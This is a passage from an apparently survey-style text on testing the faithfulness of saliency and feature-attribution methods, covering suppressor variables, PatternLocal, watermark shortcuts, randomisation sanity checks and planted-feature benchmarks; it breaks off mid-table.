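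Clark and colleagues compared sixteen methods and found that most did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. On the RIGID and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all did worse than a simple edge filter with no access to the model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN and best on XOR, but poorly when the shapes moved. This fits the finding about the two-blob images, since a map that is nearly the same for every image can be right only if the relevant pixels are always in the same place.

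The drop from white to smoothed noise doesn't measure suppression alone, because in three of the four tasks the shapes were also fainter on smoothed noise. The researchers had adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the models would be at least 80% accurate. Despite the fainter shapes, the linear model was more accurate on LIN with smoothed noise (100%) than with white noise (90%), as we'd expect if it was using the surrounding pixels to cancel the noise.

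These studies cover only the explanation methods their authors chose. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform where developers can submit the code of a new method and have it ranked on a leaderboard. The platform is designed to combine the two-blob images, XAI-TRIS and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions. One of its scores is the share of total importance that falls on the relevant pixels. Another, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the correct map.

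### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal for non-linear models, where the relevant features can differ from one input to the next. To explain the output for an input x*, it proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a linear surrogate to the model around x*, using LIME or a similar method, and keep its weights w.
2. Take real training examples and calculate the surrogate's output ỹ = wᵀx for each.
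3. Give each example a weight Π(x) that is larger the closer it is to x*. The function Π is called a kernel.
4. Regress the features on ỹ using these weights.

With centred data and a squared penalty of strength λ, the result is

a = Cov_Π(x, ỹ) / (Var_Π(ỹ) + λ)

where the subscript means that the examples are weighted by Π. This is Pattern applied to the surrogate near x*. The regression uses the surrogate's output and not the true label, because the label would explain the task and not the model.

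Their worked example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The gradient of this product is (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃). At x* = (2, 1, 0) it is (1, 2, 1), so the uncorrected explanation gives the suppressor x₃ as much importance as x₁. The surrogate's output is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂, which doesn't contain d. Its covariances with the three features are 1, 2 and 0, and the suppressor again drops out.

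Gjølbye and colleagues state that x₃ gets exactly zero for any kernel that depends only on the distance from x*. But their derivation inserts the covariances of the unweighted data, which is correct only if the kernel is flat, meaning that all examples count equally. Suppose that d has variance 1 and the kernel is exp(−‖x − x*‖²/2h²), where h is its width. The weighted data then have the covariance matrix (Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and the scores can be calculated exactly. Scaled so that x₂ gets 2, they are:

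| Kernel | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| h = 3 | 1.12 | 2 | 0.09 |
| h = 1 | 1.27 | 2 | 0.36 |
| h = 0.5 | 1.19 | 2 | 0.65 |
| h close to 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |

As the kernel narrows, the correction disappears and the original weights return because of the collider effect from the breakfast example. Among examples with x₁ close to 2, a high d must come with a low s₁, so selecting nearby examples makes the disturbance correlate with the signals. In practice, a wide kernel leaves only a small remainder, and Gjølbye and colleagues found an average score for x₃ close to zero in their own simulation. But a wide kernel also includes examples from regions where the disturbance may behave differently.

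The example also conflicts with the statistical association property, because PatternLocal highlights both x₁ and x₂ although, as with the two coins, neither alone is associated with the label. We know that they contain the signals only from the equations, not from testing each feature against the label. The same is true of the XOR images, and XAI-TRIS counts a feature as important if it is associated with the target either statistically or "by construction". Haufe and colleagues write that PatternLocal has the property "under well-defined conditions", which this example evidently does not meet.

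### How PatternLocal scored

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal beat LIME, integrated gradients and the other attribution methods on XOR and RIGID, but on RIGID with smoothed noise it did about as well as the edge filters or worse. The most informative test used the XOR task, keeping the strength of the shapes fixed while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse as the share of smoothed noise rose, while PatternLocal stayed stable. This is better evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppressors than the original benchmark's comparison between backgrounds, where the strength of the shapes also varied.

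The results on the brain scans were less clear. Each scan shows a slice of a healthy brain with three to five artificial lesions, and the classifier has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. Gjølbye and colleagues ran PatternLocal and LIME on superpixels, which are small patches of similar pixels, and scored the maps twice, once with all importance values and once with only those above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). In the table, "distance" is the earth mover's distance and "outside" is the share of importance outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

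| Method | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, top | Outside, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |

GradientSHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients. When all values count, the three gradient-based methods beat PatternLocal on both measures. When only the top values count, PatternLocal has the smallest distance, but 83% of its importance still falls outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients. The figure for integrated gradients varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to count only the top values, because superpixel methods spread moderate scores over many patches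 that a person would ignore. Their argument is reasonable, but PatternLocal leads only if we accept it and judge by distance.

### Removing the correlations before training

Suppressors work through correlations between features, so another possible correction is to remove these correlations from the data before training, which is called whitening. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five whitening transformations on small XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise. Three of them raised the average score of sixteen explanation methods almost to the level for white noise, but the improvement varied a lot between methods and models.

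Their mathematical analysis gave nearly the opposite ranking. In the two-feature problem, only partial regression, which replaces each feature with what the other features can't predict, gives the suppressor a weight of zero. On the images, it was among the least effective methods. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues note that the two-feature result doesn't carry over to more features, and conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection. Even where partial regression works, it mostly moves the suppressor into another feature. In the simplest example, it replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂, so the model no longer needs x₂ as a separate feature because x₂ is now part of the one still labelled x₁.

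### What the correction costs

LIME can explain a model without any training data, but PatternLocal needs representative examples near each input. These may be unavailable if the data are private, or too few if the input is unusual. The examples also have to be aligned, so that a given pixel or patch represents roughly the same thing in each. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this to hold for medical scans taken from standard views, but not for ordinary photographs.

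Tuning is a more serious problem. For each dataset, the researchers tried 200 settings and kept the one whose maps came closest to the known correct answers on a validation set. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, including the kernel width, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Someone explaining a real model has no correct answers to tune against, and the XOR calculation shows that whether the correction works can depend on the kernel width. The published scores are therefore probably closer to the best PatternLocal can do than to what a user should expect.

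Finally, we can no longer tell from the corrected scores whether the model used a feature. Suppose s and d have unit variance, and a model ignores x₂ and outputs x₁ = s + d. Pattern gives x₂ half the score of x₁, because both contain d. But for the better model, x₁ − x₂, it gives x₂ a score of zero, even though that model depends on x₂.

In the two-blob paper, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that a standard method highlights and that are also associated with the target. In the simplest problem, this correctly leaves x₁. In the XOR example, it would leave no features, since none of the three is associated with the label on its own.

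## When explanations follow the look of an image and not what the model learned

A suppressor gets a high score because the model puts weight on it. A saliency map can also highlight part of an image because that part is bright or has sharp edges, which has much less to do with the model. Some of the evidence comes from a controlled study that re-examines the best-known success of saliency maps, in which they showed that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

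### The watermark on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that feeds summary statistics of small image patches to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 80% and 82% respectively.

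The researchers then made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. For one photograph, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector map concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. They searched the dataset and found similar, previously unnoticed watermarks on about 20% of the horse photographs. Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the watermark. When the researchers removed it, the model no longer recognised the horse, though the deep network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector model also classified a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they added the watermark to the image.

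Thousands of maps are too many to inspect by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which groups a category's maps by similarity. It found four groups in the Fisher vector model's maps for horses: horses with riders; hurdles and other surroundings; watermarks on portrait photographs; and watermarks on landscape photographs. SpRAy also helped them discover that the deep network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding used to make the images square, which they had missed when looking through the maps themselves.

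They concluded that explanations let people judge whether a model's strategy is valid, which test accuracy does not. Other researchers have since used similar procedures to look for shortcuts, including in medical imaging. But the map is weaker evidence than it seems, because the watermark was conspicuous as well as a shortcut, and a method that highlights whatever is conspicuous could have produced the same map. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires showing the same image to models that learned different things about the watermark.

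### One watermark and three kinds of training

*Feature salience* describes such an experiment. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, to tell them apart. In the confounded condition, a translucent light-coloured logo appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced condition it appeared on half of each, and in the third condition it appeared on none. They trained 25 networks per condition.

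The confounded networks did learn the shortcut. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on new images with the same 80/20 pattern, but 0.79 on balanced images and 0.86 on images without watermarks. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on all three sets of images.

Next, the researchers took each test image with and without the watermark and made maps with five methods. Two were integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. The third was deconvolution, which passes the output backwards like a gradient but keeps only positive signals. The others were two versions of relevance propagation: LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability, and LRP-αβ, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. For comparison, they used two "explanations" that ignore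 the model altogether, the raw image and an edge filter that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. After dropping the signs of the scores, they calculated

relative importance = (mean score of the watermark's pixels) / (mean score of all pixels)

A high value could have several causes, which predict different results for watermarked images:

| Cause of high scores | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
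|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | High | Low | Low |
| Cancelling noise, as a suppressor | High | Slightly lower | Low |
| Novelty to the network | Low | Low | High |
| Salience, or how much it stands out | High | High | High |

If information were the cause, the area should score about as high without the watermark as with it, because the watermark's absence is equally informative to a confounded network. The researchers also allowed that the cause could be a mixture of these, or none of them.

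The next table gives the results, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two columns show how much of the variation in relative importance depended on whether the image had a watermark, and how much depended on whether the network's training was confounded or balanced.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training | Due to watermark | Due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
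| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51% | 0% |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. So the watermark received about twice the average importance whatever the network had learned about it, as we'd expect if salience were the main cause. Novelty seems to raise the scores further, since they were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

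The figures of 2% and 3% understate the effect of training because they include the images without a watermark, where training made little difference. Going by the published means and standard errors, the confounded and balanced scores for watermarked images differ by about 0.7 standard deviations for integrated gradients and about 1 for LRP-αβ. If the scores are roughly normal, a confounded score would exceed a balanced one about 70% of the time for integrated gradients and 76% for LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by chance. These scores are averages over five networks, so single maps would separate the conditions less well. The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but it is of little use to a developer who has only one model and no balanced counterpart to compare it with, especially as the highest scores came from networks that could not have learned the shortcut.

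These maps aren't necessarily wrong about the networks. The watermark disturbs a network trained without watermarks, lowering its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the images carry it, and a faithful map might well show this. The balanced networks are harder to explain this way, because the watermark barely affected their AUROC. But a network may have to process the watermark's pixels in order to cancel them, as with any suppressor. Before calling a particular map unfaithful, we would need to know how much the watermark changed that network's output on that image, which the researchers didn't report. Their conclusion that attributions are "largely independent of the actual model" therefore seems too strong to me. The narrower conclusion, that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a learned shortcut, is well supported.

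### Brightness and edges

To find out whether the maps follow brightness or edges, the researchers inverted the colour encoding so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. This leaves the picture and the edge filter's result unchanged, and the networks trained with the new encoding were as accurate as the old ones. Yet the watermark now lowered the importance of the area in all three conditions with GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, and in the confounded and balanced conditions with integrated gradients. It still raised the importance only with deconvolution and LRP-αβ, as it did for the edge filter.

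Gradient times input, which the three reversed methods approximate, shows how this can happen. Suppose a watermark pixel has the value 0.9 and the gradient g, so its score is 0.9g. After the inversion its value is 0.1, and a network that computes the same function of the picture has the gradient −g there, so the score is −0.1g. The score is now a ninth the size, though neither the picture nor the prediction has changed. Both scores are defensible, because they compare the pixel with a baseline of zero, which means black in one encoding and white in the other. But a reader who sees only the map can't tell that the encoding helped determine whether the watermark stood out.

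A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images. Networks were trained to distinguish 15,000 photographs of animals from 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel encoded by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded condition, the researchers darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. These networks reached an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Darkness was as informative as brightness, so a method that tracks information should give the lightness channel more importance in both cases. In every condition, four of the methods instead gave it more importance in bright images and less in dark ones. Only deconvolution gave the results expected of a method that reflects what the network learned, with slightly more importance for lightness in both dark and bright images for the confounded networks and no noticeable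 difference for the others.

### Maps that survive random weights

An older test removes everything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps of the same images from a network with random weights. If the two maps look alike, the method can't be showing what the network learned. The random network is a null model, a system that lacks what the method is supposed to find. Researchers also use random networks to check explanations of a model's internal parts. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, in networks for photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing.

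Randomising the model's layers substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

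In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their integrated gradients maps still showed the digits so clearly that the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the maps for genuine explanations.

One reason is that multiplying an image by random numbers leaves much of the image visible. A black background stays at zero, and a bright digit becomes a patch of noise in the shape of the digit. The architecture of the network is another. Take a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter w all over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Apart from at the border, its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

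∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's result is not negative and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient changes. The map therefore shows edges even if w is random.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. Most edges in a photograph of a bird belong to the bird, so a viewer can easily mistake a map of edges for the network's reasons.

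### The dispute over the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an early version of this work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of these pixels a score of zero for any network, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is also the correlation you get if you multiply the image by two sets of random numbers and compare the results. When they kept the signs of the scores, it fell to 0. They did not claim that this made the method trustworthy, and they agreed that it needs better visualisations, because people look at the picture rather than the numbers.

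The choice of task matters too. If a digit is the only thing in the image, a trained and a random network may both respond to it, and we then learn little about the method from similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. They got a similar result with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label. These are hand-picked examples, not measurements, but they show that a method that failed the original test can still produce different maps for two networks given the same image. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but worry that a careful version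 of it is too easy to pass.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different. A method can therefore do well simply because its maps are noisy, as those of the plain gradient are.

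Their other objection concerns networks with only the upper layers randomised, which we can write as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers with their trained weights. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever g is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score before and after the randomisation. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant when they randomised everything above the twelfth layer. In an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation also did better than the three gradient methods that beat guided backpropagation on randomisation. Binder and colleagues include developers of relevance propagation, which scores poorly on randomisation, but that doesn't affect the argument about φ. The argument is weaker when every layer is random,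 and guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) keeps the principle that an explanation should change when the model's parameters change, and proposes two revised versions of the test. One uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and the other does not measure similarity between saliency maps.

### What the horse case still shows

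*Feature salience* avoids some of these problems because all its networks were trained and accurate, and it doesn't depend on a measure of similarity between maps. But dropping the signs of the scores is still a problem. The watermark should count towards "dog" in a confounded network and towards neither class in a balanced one, so signed scores might have separated the two kinds of network much better. Its five methods also don't include the plain gradient and GradCAM, which passed the randomisation test.

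It is unclear how far the result extends to other networks. The networks tested had three convolutional layers and took images 128 pixels wide, with a logo that covered 12% of the image and was up to 80% opaque. The researchers ran every method on its default settings. In the horse study, LRP-αβ with the same settings highlighted the horse and rider for the large pretrained network, even though the watermark was in the picture. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a conspicuous mark does not always dominate the map.

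The Fisher vector model did rely on the watermark. We know this because it failed to detect a horse when the watermark was removed and classified a car as a horse when the watermark was present, and neither result depends on a saliency map. The map was valuable because it drew attention to the corner of the picture, after people had used the dataset for years without noticing the watermark. But a method that highlights every watermark would also have found this one, so we can't use this case to estimate how often such maps raise false alarms or miss shortcuts that are hard to see.

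SpRAy's groups are open to the same doubt. In the cat and dog study, the watermark was clearly visible in the main pattern of variation among the maps of watermarked images, however the network had been trained. SpRAy might therefore produce a "watermark" group for a network that doesn't rely on watermarks. The aeroplane padding is less open to this doubt, since plain blue strips are less conspicuous than a logo. Even there, the researchers confirmed that the network relied on the padding by changing it and watching the output. In the equivalent check for the cats and dogs, changing which images carried the watermark lowered AUROC by 13 points for the confounded networks and hardly at all for the balanced ones.

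## Testing explanations on models whose relevant features are known

In the cat and dog study, the researchers could judge the maps because they had added the watermark themselves and knew which networks relied on it. XAI-TRIS and other tests with planted features work the same way. Researchers build data in which an accurate model has to rely on features they chose, check that it does, and measure how much of the explanation falls on other features.

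Checking whether the model relies on a feature is the hard part, since a model can leave an informative feature unused. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore separates finding an artefact in the data from testing whether the model relies on it. Researchers who skip this check may count a correct explanation as wrong.

### Making the other features useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats mostly cancer patients and prints a timestamp on its images. The network could use the timestamp or the medical signs. To remove this choice, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then alter the image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to positive images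 only. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

so a model that does better must be using the alteration. With r = 0.5, the original picture contains no information about the label. The test sets had 200 images, and a guesser has practically no chance of getting 190 of them right.

The metric is the share of the total attribution that falls in the altered region F:

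Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The region has to include every place where any alteration could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model may call an image negative because the top edge is empty, and a map that highlights the empty edge is correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with r = 0.5. Each pair had one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred surroundings, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and for these nearly all the attribution should fall in the altered region. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages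 the gradients of noisy copies of the image), GradCAM and LIME did worse. The methods often did better when the evidence was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Making an alteration more visible consistently raised scores only for SHAP on watermarks.

When r is above 0.5, the birds carry some information again, and no single division of the credit is correct. Shapley values calculated on accuracy still give a lower bound on the altered region's share. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 with the altered region alone, at most r with the rest alone, and 0.5 with neither. Averaged over the two orderings, the region contributes at least ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] of the total gain of 0.5, a share of 1.5 − r. At r = 0.7, the region should get at least 80%. SHAP approximates Shapley values, but its scores fell clearly as r rose only for watermarks.

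These results probably overstate the errors. Accuracy above p* proves that a network uses the altered region, but the network may use other regions too. It may have to compare the centre of a photograph with the surroundings to detect that the centre is too dark. The surrounding pixels are then suppressors, and a faithful map should assign them some importance. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the picture.

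The same procedure gave a worse result on text. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight that people often read as its importance. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles, because the labels were otherwise random. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 8.6% of the attention. One likely reason is that the network mixes each word with its neighbours before it calculates the weights, so the weight on one word can reflect information from another.

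In a variant, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. Attention varied widely between training runs, though accuracy stayed above 97%. Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words from the review and classify it from those alone. These models selected almost only articles, but often included the random ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before analysing a real model, by training models that are certain to use known features and checking whether the chosen explanation method finds those features.

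### Cutting the connections

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, control the network instead of the labels. They start from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and asks for an explanation of one class. The score for cell i is

Lᵢ = (positive attribution in cell i) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

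On a 2 × 2 grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores ¼. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, but this doesn't guarantee that the other cells are irrelevant. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other, and a map that highlights both could be correct.

A stricter version, DiFull, passes each photograph in the two-by-two grid through the network separately and gives it its own classification output. The other three photographs cannot affect that output, so any attribution to them is an error. Two diagonally opposite cells show the same class, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

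GradCAM failed this test. Its map is max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ), where Aₖ is the k-th grid of activations in the last convolutional layer and wₖ is the gradient averaged over all positions. The gradient is zero in the disconnected cells, but GradCAM applies the same averaged weights everywhere, so it highlights the second dog as well as the first. RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the output, also highlighted disconnected cells, because the same mask can leave both their pixels and relevant ones visible.

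The gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable, since the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation also passed, although its maps hardly change when the network's weights are random. On the ordinary grid, where every cell is connected, these methods assigned positive scores nearly as often outside the correct cell as inside it.

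GradCAM did much better on the ordinary grid, partly because it explains only the last part of the network. Integrated gradients did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied it at the same layer. Blurring its input-level maps also helped, because positive and negative noise cancels. For one network, integrated gradients scored higher than GradCAM after a blur 257 pixels wide. That blur is wider than a 224-pixel grid cell, so the resulting map can show which photograph matters but little about which part of it. DiFull similarly doesn't measure whether the attribution within the correct cell is right.

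An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), adds layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well at every layer, though the result depended on the choice of propagation rules. Some of these rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so in principle someone could rewrite a network to make relevance flow into cells that cannot affect the output. *DAVE* (2026) applies the grid test to vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

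### Making the model robust to erasure

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, attribute some of these failures to the model. A method may test whether the sky matters in a photograph of a camel by painting over the sky and checking whether the model's output changes. But the model was never trained on photographs with painted-over skies, and its output may change for that reason alone.

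They define the correct explanation by dividing each input x into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the part selected by m, the smallest mask of ones and zeros that satisfies

p(y | x ⊙ m) = p(y | x)

p(y | x ⊙ (1 − m)) = p(y)

where y is the label and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The signal contains all the information about the label and the distractor contains none. The distractor is thus irrelevant to the target, while a shortcut is part of the signal because it predicts the label.

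This definition also counts a suppressor as signal, although the statistical association property would exclude it. In the example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, a mask must include x₂ to meet the first condition.

Their explanation method looks for the smallest mask that leaves the model's output almost unchanged when random filler q replaces everything else:

E[‖f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q) − f(x)‖] ≤ ε

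The filler comes from a distribution Q, such as uniform colours. A model is robust to Q if no other filler would give smaller masks on average. The paper's theorem states that the method recovers the true signal if the model is robust to Q and is the best possible predictor, and if the signal contains no redundant parts. The ideal filler would be distractors from other real images, since these keep the image realistic and give the best predictor no information about the label. A grey rectangle works equally well only if the model responds to it as it would to a real distractor. The paper concludes that the method fails to recover the signal if the model isn't robust in this sense.

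Ordinary training doesn't produce this robustness, so they developed Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), which changes the model as follows:

1. Copy the original model, and give every training image a mask that keeps all of it.
2. With the copy fixed, adjust the masks to make them smaller while keeping the copy's output on the masked image close to its output on the full image.
3. Round the masks to ones and zeros, keeping fewer pixels in each round.
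4. With the masks fixed, train the copy to give the same output on masked and full images, and to match the original model on full images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then return the masks and the tuned copy.

They tested DiET on two datasets with known signals. One has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractors. The other has chest X-rays, with a barely visible patch of noise added to every normal image. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images instead, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which confirms that the model relied on it. The table shows how much the pixels of the true signal overlap with an equal number of top-ranked pixels, where 1 is a perfect match. FullGrad combines gradients from all layers of the network.

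| Method | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| GradCAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

GradCAM scored zero partly because it is biased towards the centre of the image and could not highlight patches near the edge. On the digits, a B-cos network, whose structure makes it easier to interpret, scored 0.465 without tuning.

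### Which model does the tuned copy explain?

The masks describe the tuned copy, so they explain the original only to the extent that the two models work the same way. The two models' predictions agreed on 99.6% of the digits, 100% of the X-rays and 99.5% of a set of celebrity portraits. But suppose two marks always appear together and the original uses only the larger one. Because DiET favours small masks, the copy could switch to the smaller mark without changing any predictions, and the mask would then highlight a feature the original ignores. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the signal has no redundant parts, which is unlikely to be true of most real images.

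Bhalla and colleagues also measured how much the output changed when they erased the true distractors. For the digits, the change was 0.107 in the original model and 0.027 in the tuned copy. For the X-rays, it was 0.0032 in the original and 0.0009 in the copy. The original X-ray model's output hardly changed, so the masks probably describe that model well. In the digit model, the tuning removed about three quarters of the original's sensitivity to the distractors.

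The copy is a poor guide to how the original behaves on altered images, but it may still show which parts of an ordinary image the original uses. When the researchers erased the lowest-ranked pixels and tested the original model, DiET's rankings generally did better than those of gradient-based methods. A developer can avoid the difference between the two models by deploying the tuned copy. Tuning requires access to the model and its training data, though for the digits 1,500 unlabelled images worked almost as well.

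### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Developers most need explanations to reveal shortcuts they haven't thought of. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on a network with a known shortcut. They trained it on images of birds placed against sky and dogs placed against a bamboo forest, and it was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone. Most of the explanation methods they tried highlighted the background.

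They took this as the correct explanation, but Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images could also be highly accurate on the animals alone. Accuracy on the backgrounds therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the animals. Also, a background with a dog cut out of it still shows the dog's outline.

The 2020 study also had 54 people rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for sale. The median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds when the maps came from the gradient or SmoothGrad, but 3 for both models when they came from integrated gradients. Some participants still recommended the faulty model.

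In the follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished known shortcuts from unknown ones. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. They then added the planted signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and as normal if the share stayed below 10% for every class and signal.

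They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. All the images in this comparison contained the tag.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
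| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

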